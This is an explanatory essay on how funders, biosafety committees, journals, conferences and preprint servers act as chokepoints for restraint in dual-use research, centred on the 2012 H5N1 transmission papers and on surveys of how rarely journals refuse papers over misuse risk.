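# Journals, funders and conferences as chokepoints for restraint in research

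## What is a gatekeeper in research, and when can one replace agreement among researchers?

Before anyone reads a piece of research, a funding agency has usually paid for it, a committee has approved it, an editor or conference organiser has selected it, and a website has put it online. People at each stage can say no, mostly because of quality or cost. Some research can also cause harm, through a laboratory accident or misuse of the results, so the same people sometimes exercise restraint. Restraint means not doing, delaying, altering or not publishing research because of the harm it could cause.

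A chokepoint is a stage that most work in a field must pass and where a few people can stop it. The gatekeeper is the person or body that decides what gets through. Some chokepoints are harder to get around than others. Virologists have few alternatives to an agency that funds most of their country's virology, whereas an author rejected by one of dozens of journals can try another.

The difficult cases mostly concern dual-use research, which has a legitimate purpose but could also be used to cause harm. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a large public funder of medical research, calls the most serious part of it "dual-use research of concern". *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) gives the agency's definition as life-science work reasonably expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that somebody could directly misapply,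 with broad consequences for public health and safety. Comparable problems arise in computer security, where a paper may explain how to break into a product that millions of people use, and in machine learning, where a method may work as well for fraud as for its intended purpose.

### From grant to download

In a hypothetical case, a university virologist wants to know whether a livestock virus could change in a way that lets it escape the current vaccine. The answer could help vaccine makers prepare a better product, but it could also help someone who wanted to ruin a country's herds.

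A scientist starts with a grant proposal. Other scientists score it, and officials at the funding agency decide whether to fund it, sometimes with conditions. They can stop the project while it is still a plan, but they have only her description of it to go on. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* (Murdock and Koepsell, 2014) treats the relation between funder and scientist as what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which one party engages another for knowledge it lacks and so cannot fully check the work. The scientist also has her own interests, above all in publishing where colleagues will notice, because her career depends on it.

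Next, her university's institutional biosafety committee reviews certain biological experiments before they begin, and it can withhold approval or require stronger containment. A separate ethics board (in the United States, an institutional review board) reviews studies on human participants, so it never sees her project, which has none. Whether anyone considers deliberate misuse depends on where she works and which organism she studies. Musunuri and colleagues reported in 2021 that US institutions with federal funding had to assess dual-use risk only for seven classes of experiment on fifteen listed agents. Publicly funded work to enhance potential pandemic pathogens required a further review. Canada required every institution that worked with pathogens or toxins to assess dual-use risk, regardless of who funded the work.

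Hardly anyone outside the laboratory watches the experiments. The university can halt the work and the funder can stop paying for it, but both rely largely on what the researcher tells them. Once she has her result, the people who handle it afterwards can decide only who else learns it and in how much detail.

A researcher sends a manuscript to a journal. The editor may reject it immediately, which is called a desk rejection, or send it out for peer review, in which two or three specialists judge whether the work is sound and worth publishing. The editor considers their advice, decides whether to publish, and can also ask for cuts. Reviewers may not think about misuse unless the journal tells them to, and Musunuri and colleagues report that only a minority of life-science journals have a written policy on it. After acceptance, the paper goes up on the publisher's site, and the data and any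 code go to public repositories. The repositories' operators can take files down, but other people may already have copies.

Musunuri and colleagues want dual-use review at all of these stages, from the conception of a project to its dissemination. They write that concerns should ideally surface early, but that in practice many become apparent only when scientists write up their results for release. Funders and committees have the most power to prevent an experiment, but they must decide when the least is known about what it will find. By the time an editor sees the results, the experiment has already been done.

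### Journals, conferences and preprint servers

Virologists, like most scientists, treat a conference talk as a preview and the journal article as the publication that counts. In machine learning, computer security and much of the rest of computer science, the conference paper is the finished publication, and hiring committees treat it as one. The usual explanation is that conferences are faster. A conference with a fixed date has to accept or reject papers within a few months, while a journal may take a year or more over successive revisions, by which time a new attack or model may no longer be interesting. Habit also plays a part, because newcomers want to publish at the few annual meetings where the best work already appears.

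The difference between journals and conferences matters for restraint. A journal editor typically stays in post for years, receives manuscripts one at a time and can take as long as necessary to negotiate over a troublesome one. A conference relies on a volunteer committee that changes from year to year and must judge every submission by a single deadline. The largest machine learning conferences receive many thousands of submissions. In *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*, Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024) advise organisers to recruit a separate ethics committee, smaller and drawn from more disciplines, for the papers that reviewers flag. They acknowledge that every added policy makes more work for authors, reviewers and organisers, many of whom are unpaid.

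A preprint is a paper that its authors put online before, or without, peer review. Preprint servers, such as arXiv for physics, mathematics and computing or bioRxiv for biology, screen submissions only lightly, and papers usually appear within days. Cranor and colleagues judge that these archives, despite their benefits, do not provide the oversight that publishers and conferences do. Musunuri and colleagues argue that preprinting removes a safeguard, because nobody can redact hazardous information once it is on a public server. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how reliably peer review catches dual-use risks, so it is unclear how much protection is lost. If the virologist posts her manuscript on the day she submits it, her editor can still refuse to publish it, but the result will already be public.

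### Restraint by consensus and restraint by gatekeeper

Researchers can also restrain themselves by consensus, when most people in a field agree not to do something and the rest go along out of conviction or fear of their colleagues' opinion. Influenza researchers did this in 2012, when they paused certain experiments on H5N1 bird flu during a dispute over two papers about its transmission. The strengths of consensus are that the people deciding understand the work, nobody has to enforce anything, and a pause can cover experiments that no editor has yet seen. But funding rules also helped sustain the 2012 pause. Murdock and Koepsell relate that it continued into the next year while scientists with NIH money waited for new rules on funding.

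Agreement among researchers is harder to maintain when more groups are involved. Suppose each group capable of an experiment has a 99 per cent chance of abstaining, and the groups decide independently. With ten groups, the chance that all of them abstain is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 per cent. With a hundred groups it is 37 per cent, and with five hundred it is below 1 per cent. Real groups do not decide independently, and a strong norm can make unanimous restraint more likely than this calculation implies. But the norm also tends to weaken as a field grows. Newcomers took no part in the original discussion, and some of them work in other countries or in companies. The more rivals hold back, the more credit a group can gain by going ahead.

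Unlike agreement among researchers, a gatekeeper's power does not weaken as a field grows. If five agencies fund nearly all the work in a field, they can stop an experiment by all refusing to fund it, whether the field has fifty laboratories or five thousand, and they need not persuade the laboratories that they are right. This makes the method attractive, but it is also the main objection to it, because a few people who may be mistaken overrule everyone else. Their refusals also block useful work, such as the vaccine research that was waiting for the virologist's answer. The advantage disappears if there are many gatekeepers and an author needs approval from only one.

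### When a third party can prevent harm

Legal scholars have studied a related problem in corporate fraud. An accountant who refuses to certify false accounts, or a lawyer who refuses to draw up the papers, can stop a fraud that the police have not noticed. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold such people liable for failing to do so. He called this gatekeeper liability, meaning liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from the wrongdoers.

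Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four criteria for when it is appropriate to make gatekeepers prevent misconduct. First, the misconduct must be serious, and workable penalties on the wrongdoers must be unable to deter it. Second, the gatekeepers must lack adequate reasons to intervene already, since otherwise a legal duty would add little. Third, they must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, regardless of the wrongdoers' preferences and market alternatives. Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce them to detect it at reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties, because a gatekeeper with policing duties may become harder for everybody to deal with.

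Research fits this scheme imperfectly. The virologist is not a wrongdoer. Her experiment is legal and probably useful, and an editor who prints it seldom has a penalty to fear. The criterion about private incentives therefore changes its meaning. For Kraakman, a gatekeeper without incentives was a reason to bring in liability; where nobody is going to impose liability, the same lack of incentive simply predicts that the work will get through. With that adjustment, his analysis yields four questions about any gatekeeper in research:

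- Does the gatekeeper see the work in time?
- Can it refuse?
- Can authors easily go elsewhere?
- Has it the motive and the expertise to refuse for the public's sake?

Whether the virologist's editor sees the work in time depends on the harm. She is too late to help if the danger is that an altered virus escapes from the laboratory, but in time if the danger is that a reader repeats the work, provided that no preprint is already up. Detecting hazards also takes effort, as Kraakman's criterion implies, and an editor with forty manuscripts on her desk may miss a hazard that only a specialist would recognise.

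A gatekeeper can refuse work, which many bodies that advise on dangerous research cannot do. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, for example, advises the American government but cannot order a journal to do anything. Gatekeepers can also influence research in weaker and subtler ways. Zittrain recalls Kraakman's distinction between whistleblowers, who alert the authorities, bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones, who know a client over a long period and can shape what the client does. A peer reviewer who warns an editor about misuse resembles a whistleblower, and a volunteer who screens a preprint server's queue is a sort of bouncer. A funder three years into a five-year grant could act as a chaperone.

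Going elsewhere might delay the virologist by a few weeks. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, wrote that the success of gatekeeping, especially against intentional misconduct, depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can bypass honest gatekeepers. Funders have the same difficulty as editors. Murdock and Koepsell note that Ron Fouchier, the Dutch virologist behind one of the H5N1 papers, objected to American control and carried on with money from the European Union. Sometimes people can do without an intermediary altogether, as Zittrain describes in the case of file sharing. The software company Grokster lost a copyright case at the US Supreme Court in 2005, but the loss had no practical effect on the spread of file-sharing programs, the newest of which often ran without any central service that a court could shut down. Similarly, a researcher with her own website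 can publish without a journal.

Motive is harder to judge from outside. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) lists among the recognised flaws of corporate gatekeepers that they depend financially on the clients they monitor and may care more about escaping liability than preventing wrongdoing. A journal likewise depends on its authors, and a startling result brings it readers and citations. Legal pressure can also give a gatekeeper a reason not to screen what it hosts. Zittrain recounts that in 1995 a New York court held the online service Prodigy to the demanding standard of a publisher because it screened its users' messages. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might want to become more passive in future. Congress overrode the decision the following year, but the same incentive applies to anybody who hosts other people's work.

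A well-meaning gatekeeper may still lack the knowledge to judge the risks. Cranor and colleagues quote a warning in the ethics guidelines of USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, that authors should not expect institutional review boards to understand security research well. The virologist's editor may know a great deal about viruses but almost nothing about who would want to misuse one.

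Most projects face several gatekeepers, and how well one works depends partly on the others. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, a *Virginia Law Review* article about business transactions, extends the theory to gatekeepers who depend on one another to deter fraud. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, their interaction can leave gaps as well as overlaps. The virologist's project could easily slip through such a gap. Her funder assumes that the biosafety committee will consider misuse. The committee checks how the virus is contained and considers publication the journal's responsibility. The editor sees that both the funder and the committee have approved the work, and publishes it.

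## What did Science and Nature do with the H5N1 transmission papers?

By 2011 two groups, working separately, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers most often use to predict how a strain will behave in people. Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, submitted his group's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, submitted his to *Nature*. NIH had funded both projects. The editors agreed in principle to leave out the details, but they published both papers in full in May and June 2012, after the US government had failed to find a way to share those details privately.

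H5N1 seldom infects people and hardly ever passes between them, but by 2012 it had killed about 60 per cent of those with confirmed infections. Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, notes that scientists dispute this figure because it leaves out people who caught the virus but never saw a doctor. Before the two studies, nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. The two studies were gain-of-function research, a broad term for experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. Much of this research is uncontroversial, such as engineering microbes to make human insulin. The disputed experiments make a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent.

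### Who asked for the review

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed the manuscripts at the US government's request, according to the board's own documents. Its members said so in an article of 31 January 2012 explaining their decision, which appears in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) also describes the review as a government assignment. Resnik (2024), in a table of key events in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, instead lists the review as one that *Science* and *Nature* requested. The board's version deserves more weight, since its members received the request. Resnik's entry also omits the board's earlier advice to redact and mentions only its eventual support for full publication.

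In the January article, the board's members credited the journals and their peer reviewers, along with the government, with recognising before publication that others could misuse the results. It is less clear who raised the alarm first. Imperiale and Casadevall, who both sat on the board at the time, write in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) only that the government learned about the submitted manuscripts. According to *H5N1*, an unsigned online timeline, Fouchier himself informed NIH in late September 2011. This is plausible because the work was no longer secret by then. Fouchier had announced his result at an influenza conference in Malta that month, according to Cohen's *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* (2012).

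### The recommendation to redact

The board had faced a similar question in 2005, over papers on reconstructing the 1918 pandemic flu virus, and had advised open publication. In late 2011 its members voted unanimously to recommend redaction for the first time. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) made the advice public on 20 December. The board wanted the papers to report their general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted the authors to explain the public health benefits and describe their safety precautions. The Department of Health and Human Services, of which NIH is part, agreed and forwarded the advice to the authors and editors, none of whom had to follow it.

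The board thought that most of the benefit came from the finding itself and most of the danger from the methods. Once governments knew that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, they could prepare for a natural pandemic without knowing how the laboratories had produced the change, but anyone who wanted a weapon would need those details. The members acknowledged that they could not easily estimate the chance of misuse, which depended on the intentions and abilities of unknown people and on the state of public health defences. But they judged the potential harm unusually large, and feared a virus that might kill more people than the 1918 pandemic. Butler reported in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that the members also feared full publication would prompt more laboratories to take up the work, making an accidental release more likely.

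Paul Keim, the biologist who chaired the board, did not expect the details to stay secret for ever. In an interview for CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), he compared them with the design of nuclear weapons, which had eventually got out. He wanted to give vaccine and drug developers a head start, and he called the recommendation a request to postpone publication rather than censorship. Several scientists objected that the details would leak anyway, but if the purpose was a head start, as Keim said, a delay of a year or two would still have been useful.

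Bruce Alberts, editor-in-chief of *Science*, supported the board's mission but worried about withholding information from responsible flu researchers. He said his decision would depend heavily on whether the government produced a written, transparent plan for giving the omitted material to everyone who requested it for legitimate health work. Philip Campbell, his counterpart at *Nature*, also considered it essential that flu researchers have the full details. Both journals agreed in principle to redact the papers on that condition. Fouchier's group disagreed with the board but had "grudgingly agreed" to make changes, according to his colleague Albert Osterhaus, and had already sent *Science* a revised manuscript.

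Alberts and Campbell were asking for managed access, in which a journal publishes a paper but only vetted applicants can see its sensitive details. The demand was reasonable, because redaction without managed access would have kept the details from laboratories that were watching for dangerous strains in countries where H5N1 circulated. But neither journal could create such a system alone, so their agreement to redact now depended on whether the government could deliver one.

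### A moratorium and a meeting in Geneva

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day moratorium in a letter that *Science* and *Nature* published jointly (Richards, *A Call to Stop H5N1 Research*). They promised to stop experiments that might make highly pathogenic H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and to do no further work with the strains that already spread between ferrets. NIH and other American agencies that conducted or funded such research said they would observe the pause too. The researchers ended it only after a year (Epstein, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, 2025). The moratorium did not settle what should happen to the two finished papers.

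The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people, most of them flu researchers, to Geneva on 16 and 17 February to consider that question. They read the full and the redacted manuscripts under tight security and concluded that redacting the papers was not viable. They preferred full disclosure after a delay, during which authorities could review the safety of the laboratories and explain the research to the public.

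The virologists argued first against redaction on the grounds that the details would help surveillance. A health laboratory that knew them could look for similar changes in viruses from birds and patients, and might detect a dangerous strain early. The people who needed the information worked in many countries, and the participants doubted that anyone could supply them all and still keep it confidential. They also did not think redaction would hinder a capable adversary, because both groups had used familiar techniques and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who thought the experiments should never have taken place, told Butler that many flu researchers had already seen the papers and that restricting them would achieve little.

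Relations between countries also mattered. Flu researchers depend on governments to share virus samples, and under a framework that WHO's member states adopted in 2011, those who receive samples are expected to share the benefits. A country that had supplied samples might reasonably resent an American decision to withhold what scientists had learned from them.

The argument about familiar techniques weakens the one about surveillance. If any competent virologist could fill in the gaps, redaction would have hindered legitimate laboratories less than the Geneva group claimed, though it might still have hindered people with less skill. The meeting also had limited authority, because most participants belonged to the field whose work was in dispute, and WHO had asked them to find practical solutions for two papers rather than to debate whether such research was worth its risks. The US government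 still opposed full publication when the meeting ended.

### The second vote

On 29 February Fouchier told a meeting in Washington that people had misunderstood his results. He said that ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air did not die, and that the virus spread less efficiently than seasonal flu. But the previous autumn, according to the conference newspaper in Malta, he had said that it spread as efficiently as seasonal flu, and in November he had told *Science* that it was probably one of the most dangerous viruses anyone could make. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that had funded both projects, said that the researchers should revise their manuscripts and the board should review them again. He said the revisions had less to do with new data than with understanding the old data clearly. *Science* contacted seven of the board's 23 members, and all of them said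 that at first sight the clarifications had not changed their views.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March. Its members read the revised papers, questioned both authors, consulted health officials and journal editors, and received a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for publication of the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some further scientific clarification.

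NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the revised manuscripts would not enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air. New information about how H5N1 was evolving in the wild had persuaded them that the details would be useful for surveillance. They also worried that other countries would be less willing to cooperate if the United States appeared to be withholding health information.

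The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus appeared to be as pathogenic as its natural parent and that his paper contained immediately usable information. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because he had worked with less virulent strains. They also doubted that the research would help surveillance soon, because viruses in nature might evolve along other paths and the existing surveillance system was too slow to detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

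Board member Michael Osterholm then wrote to NIH criticising how it had set up the second review, according to MDedge's *Controversy over H5N1 flu continues*. NIH was in an awkward position because it had paid for the research under review. On 20 April its director, Francis Collins, announced that he and the health secretary accepted the board's advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, and the blog emptywheel noted that the journal had devoted the entire issue to H5N1 and made it free to read.

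### Why managed access failed

At the March meeting, the board asked about the government's plan for sharing the details. More than three months after the promise, officials said they were still exploring the idea but had not found a workable way to do it.

One obstacle was National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which the Reagan administration issued in 1985 and which still guided American research policy. Imperiale and Casadevall write that it left only two options for the results of fundamental research, open publication or classification. Classification was impractical here because the scientists had done the work in an unclassified environment. The biologist Ron Atlas also pointed out to Holtcamp that the United States cannot classify foreign research, and one of the two laboratories was in the Netherlands. The directive limited what the government could impose, but an editor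 could still withhold details by agreement with the authors, as the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* did in 2013 with the sequence of a newly reported toxin.

Export-control law, which covers sending sensitive information abroad as well as selling goods, would have been an obstacle to voluntary redaction. According to CTV News, in *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*, these laws applied whenever information had to be withheld for security reasons, and would have prevented anyone from sharing the redacted parts of either paper. The government could therefore let everyone read the methods, but once it had asked for their removal, it had no ready legal way to send them to a flu laboratory in Vietnam, for example.

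Somebody would also have had to run the scheme. The Geneva group had said this would require criteria for access, an organisation to apply them, secure delivery, confidentiality among the recipients and rules on liability. Ken Berns, a molecular geneticist on the board, told Holtcamp that the board changed its mind partly because there was no good international mechanism for getting the details to those who needed them and "no agency was willing to take it on".

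Officially, the board changed its advice because new information had altered the balance of risk and benefit, but there is further evidence for Berns's account. According to CTV News, one member said after the March meeting that the board would have preferred to stand by redaction. Butler and Ledford reported in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that Ebright considered the reversal a practical decision, because much of the information was already public and the rest was likely to leak. The history of Kawaoka's paper also raises doubts about the official explanation. Nature's *The NSABB explains its recommendations for influenza papers* shows that Keim was already defending redaction of that paper in January, even though its virus was not highly pathogenic. The news that the ferrets had survived therefore cannot explain why the board later approved the paper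 unanimously.

But the lack of a sharing mechanism cannot explain the whole result either, because it affected both papers equally and six members still opposed one while supporting the other. They must have been judging how dangerous each paper was. According to *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* (Yong, 2012), Keim suspected that the board would have voted against publication again if the manuscripts had come back unchanged. He also said a new federal policy, which the government released as the board met, had influenced his own view. It required funding agencies to screen proposals for research on H5N1 and other listed agents, which gave him some confidence that officials would catch the next dangerous experiment earlier.

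The practical failure and the new information most likely both mattered. The failure removed the board's preferred option from December and left a choice between full publication and none. The revised papers and the new evidence then persuaded two thirds of the voting members that publishing Fouchier's paper in full was acceptable. Outsiders could not check that judgement at the time because the security briefing was classified and the new epidemiological data were still confidential.

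### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government was also reviewing Fouchier's manuscript under Dutch law, as Collins acknowledged in April 2012. It maintained that the manuscript fell under the European Union's export-control rules, so Fouchier needed a licence to send it to *Science* in the United States. He objected that the rules exempted basic scientific research but applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April. Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court. A district court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling whether scientists need a licence for such a paper.

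The Dutch government had no authority over what *Science* printed, but it claimed the power to forbid Fouchier to send the paper abroad. An export licence requirement is a stronger control than an editor's refusal in that it applies to every foreign journal the author might try. It is also much stronger than the NSABB's advice, but the Dutch requirement covered only papers sent from the Netherlands and could not have affected Kawaoka's.

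### What the editors could control

Alberts and Campbell had most control over timing. *Nature* published more than four months after the board's advice became public, and *Science* about six months after. During that time the researchers began their moratorium, WHO held its meeting and the US government introduced its new policy on dual-use research. Fouchier himself later said the delay had been necessary to investigate the issue and explain it to the public.

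The editors also influenced the wording. *Science* gave Fouchier extra space to set out the health benefits, and his revised paper stated plainly that the airborne virus had not killed the ferrets. He said that the original had included this information less explicitly, and that some board members had misunderstood how lethal the virus was. If Fouchier was right, a careful edit before the first review might have prevented part of the dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* describes both papers as modified versions, but the changes clarified the research without removing the details that had worried the board in December.

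The editors received the manuscripts too late to affect the experiments. They could not control Fouchier's talk in Malta or recall the copies that other flu researchers had read. They also showed little desire to reject the papers. Campbell said that *Nature* was delighted when the board approved Kawaoka's paper.

The editors also could not have stopped either author from taking a rejected paper to another publisher. Neither had much reason to do so while Science and Nature, two of the most prestigious journals, were still willing to publish him. Since then, as Imperiale and Casadevall point out, biologists have also gained preprint servers and journals that will print almost anything for a fee. When the controversy over gain-of-function experiments revived in 2014, the US government paused funding for them.

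## How often do journals stop or change a paper because it could be misused?

Journals almost never refuse a paper because someone could misuse it, and they seldom ask authors to remove anything for that reason. The H5N1 dispute was an exception, although leading editors had agreed on how to treat such papers eight years before it began.

### The editors' statement of 2003

Three experiments published in 2001 and 2002 alarmed security specialists. Australian researchers trying to sterilise mice for pest control altered the mousepox virus and found that it killed even vaccinated animals. A second team assembled a working poliovirus from mail-order DNA. A third team's comparison of smallpox with the virus in its vaccine suggested a way to make the vaccine virus deadlier. Some critics wanted journals to ban such papers or cut their methods sections. *Dual dual-use research of concern* (Satyanarayana,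 2011) reports that the researchers and editors were unwilling to change the papers and argued that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks.

After the anthrax letters of 2001, scientists also feared that the government would intervene. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, describes a 2002 law that required US agencies to safeguard "sensitive but unclassified" information, a phrase that officials might have stretched to cover basic biology. Several advocates of controls warned biologists that if they did not start the discussion themselves, others would impose harsher controls.

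At the urging of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), the US National Academy of Sciences brought scientists, editors, security experts and officials together for two days. A group of 32 editors, most of them American, then agreed a joint statement, which *Science*, *Nature*, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) and the ASM journals published in early 2003. In it they accepted four things:

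- Papers must contain enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work.
- The fear of misuse is legitimate, and editors should deal with it responsibly.
- Journals should set up a process for reviewing papers that raise it.
- If the potential harm of publishing a paper outweighs the potential benefit to society, the editor should consider modifying or refusing it.

The statement was voluntary. Its first and last points conflict, because the details an honest laboratory needs to repeat an experiment are usually the ones a malicious reader would need. The editors left each journal to weigh the two points, and some signatories openly worried that security restrictions would hold back science.

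### What a security review involves

Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, sets out its current procedure in *Dual Use Research of Concern*. Where regulations exist, authors must disclose whether their study counts as dual-use research of concern and name the authority that approved it, with the reference number. If the material could be harmful outside the laboratory, they must also describe how they contained it. An editor who is still worried can consult outside experts and have the risks reviewed separately from the science. The editor can then reject the paper, and the publisher can remove one already published.

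Much depends on the first step, the author's declaration, because without one the editor has to notice the problem herself. An author in a country without dual-use rules has nothing to declare, and even where rules exist, they may not cover the dangerous experiment. For example, the US government's 2012 list of fifteen agents did not include mousepox, the virus used in the experiment that had done most to start the debate.

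Journals also differ in the help they can call on. Imperiale and Casadevall write that the ASM journals have a protocol for these manuscripts and many advisers with microbiological and safety expertise, but that journals often have to decide alone. They had argued for a national board to advise editors, but in 2018 there was still none. Publishers and editors who met at the World Health Organization in September 2025 described much the same tools as Springer Nature's: author declarations, expert review and a way to refer hard cases upwards. WHO's report of the meeting, *Governance of dual-use research*, lists the obstacles they mentioned, including differing definitions of dual-use research and researchers who are unaware of the issue.

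### Counts and surveys

The publishers' own figures are the most direct evidence. Rappert reports that after the ASM journals adopted the 2003 guidance, their editors sent 3 of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts for additional security review. The *Nature* group received 74,000 biology submissions over four or five years up to 2008, identified 28 as having dual-use potential (about one in 2,600), and rejected none of them on those grounds. Satyanarayana wrote in 2011 that *Science* and *PNAS* each saw about one such paper a year, and that no journal had yet rejected a paper as a biosecurity risk.

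Musunuri and colleagues mention a journal that turned down manuscripts on smallpox and anthrax because of security concerns. Changes short of refusal are somewhat more common than the famous cases suggest. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2014) records that editors had "on several occasions" persuaded authors to redact or modify details. Nobody has a full list of these negotiations because journals keep them confidential.

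These figures come from a handful of prestigious publishers that had adopted policies. David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, and his colleagues asked a random sample of 400 life-science journals whether they had a policy on dual-use papers. Holtcamp reports that, of the 155 journals that replied, twelve (7.7 per cent) had a written policy and nine (5.8 per cent) had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled such manuscripts without having heard the term "dual use", and another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

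Only 39 per cent of the journals responded, so the true share with a written policy could be quite different from 7.7 per cent. It would be lower if journals with a policy were more likely to respond, and it would be 3 per cent if none of the journals that did not respond had one. However, a random sample gives a plant ecology journal the same weight as a virology journal. Dangerous papers are likely to go to a small number of specialist and high-prestige journals, so the share of those papers submitted to a journal with a written policy could be much higher than the share of journals that have one.

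In an online survey published in 2012, Patrone, Resnik and Chin questioned 127 chief editors of life-science journals in 27 countries. Only 11 had any experience of biosecurity review, and none had ever refused a submission on biosecurity grounds. Yet about three quarters agreed that editors have a responsibility to consider such risks. They agreed much less on what to do about a particular paper. Minari, Yoshizawa and Shinomiya cite this survey in *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* (2020) to support their view that journals and reviewers hardly ever reject papers for reasons of safety or security.

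Written policies have since become more common, at least among leading journals. Hurst and Bobier recently examined the editorial policies of top-ranked journals and found that roughly half of those in the life sciences had a policy covering dual-use research, compared with 22 per cent of those in artificial intelligence. Their figure and Resnik's can't be used to measure a trend, because Hurst and Bobier looked at top-ranked journals and Resnik at a random sample of the whole field. These figures also don't measure how often editors use the policies. The journal *Environmental Health Perspectives* began checking submissions for dual-use potential in 2009, and three years later its science editor told Holtcamp that it had received no papers with that potential.

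### Why editors refuse so little

The reassuring explanation is that very little biology research is dangerous enough to refuse. Two studies by NIH researchers, both described by Holtcamp, give this some support. In one, researchers reviewed 734 research registrations submitted to NIH's biosafety committee and at first flagged 1.6 per cent, about a dozen, as possible dual-use research of concern. After a closer look, they concluded that nobody could readily use the data or products of any of the flagged projects to harm the public.

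The other study makes the journals' figures look less reassuring. Its reviewers read 3,444 annual progress summaries from 2009 and flagged 2.9 per cent as having some dual-use potential. At that rate the *Nature* journals would have flagged more than 2,000 of their 74,000 submissions instead of 28. The comparison is rough, because the *Nature* journals cover far more than medical research and their editors may have used a stricter standard. But such a large gap suggests that the number of flags depends heavily on how hard people look. Rappert also finds the low counts remarkable because the United States put billions of dollars into biodefence after 2001, much of it for civilian research on subjects likely to cause concern, and reviewers still identified almost nothing.

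Editors may well miss hazards, since few have any training in security. The official definition of dual-use research of concern does not help them much, because it depends on what misuse one can "reasonably" anticipate. Imperiale and Casadevall concluded that judging this requires a risk assessment beyond most scientists, reviewers and editors. Sometimes the necessary information is classified, as when the mousepox researchers and their editors needed to know who might possess smallpox to judge how much their result mattered.

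Until recently there was little independent evidence to check the editors' judgement against. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) screened 52,000 bioRxiv papers with keyword filters and a large language model for *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, which they call the first systematic analysis of dual-use content on open preprint servers. A similar audit of journal submissions would need the publishers' cooperation, because rejected manuscripts are confidential.

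Some editors have also published papers after being warned of the danger. In 2005 *PNAS* accepted a mathematical model of a terrorist attack on the American milk supply with botulinum toxin. The Department of Health and Human Services asked the journal not to publish it. The editors delayed the paper, then published it with an editorial in which they argued that the public should know about the danger and that open inquiry makes people safer in the end. Critics of self-regulation reply that scientists and editors are poor judges of whether to publish because they have an interest in publishing.

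A better argument for editors' reluctance to refuse a paper is that it can easily be published elsewhere. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, argued in 2004 that preventing publication of basic research would achieve little, since the information would come out through another journal, a website or a conference, or someone would repeat the work. At the time of Satyanarayana's article, journals in Russia, China and India had no dual-use policies. An editor who believes a refused paper will just go to a less careful journal has a reason to keep it and negotiate over the wording.

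Journals probably intervene so rarely more because editors and reviewers miss risks or are unwilling to act than because few papers are dangerous, at least outside the few journals with experienced advisers. The counts cannot settle this because they omit worrying results that researchers never submitted, and papers that editors disliked for their risks but rejected as not interesting enough.

### The 1918 influenza virus: review, then full publication

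In 2005 *Science* received a paper by researchers who had reconstructed the 1918–19 pandemic influenza virus from its gene sequences. *Nature* was publishing the last of those sequences at about the same time. The US health secretary asked the newly created National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. Its members unanimously recommended publication, judging that the scientific benefit outweighed the risk of misuse. *Science* printed the paper with an editorial on its security implications.

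The review had little power to stop the paper. Donald Kennedy, then editor-in-chief of *Science*, said afterwards that he would have published it even if the board had advised against it. The board's approval therefore gave the journal political cover and a public justification, but publication did not depend on it. A journal's restraint can also depend heavily on one person. Six years later, Kennedy's successor, Bruce Alberts, agreed in principle to redact Fouchier's paper when the same board asked.

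### The botulinum toxin: a sequence held back

In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published a report of a new botulinum toxin but withheld the toxin's genetic sequence. Existing antisera, the antibody treatments for botulism, apparently could not neutralise the toxin, and anyone with the sequence could have made it by standard techniques. The editors and authors consulted several US government agencies before publication, and the journal promised to keep the sequence confidential until there was an antidote.

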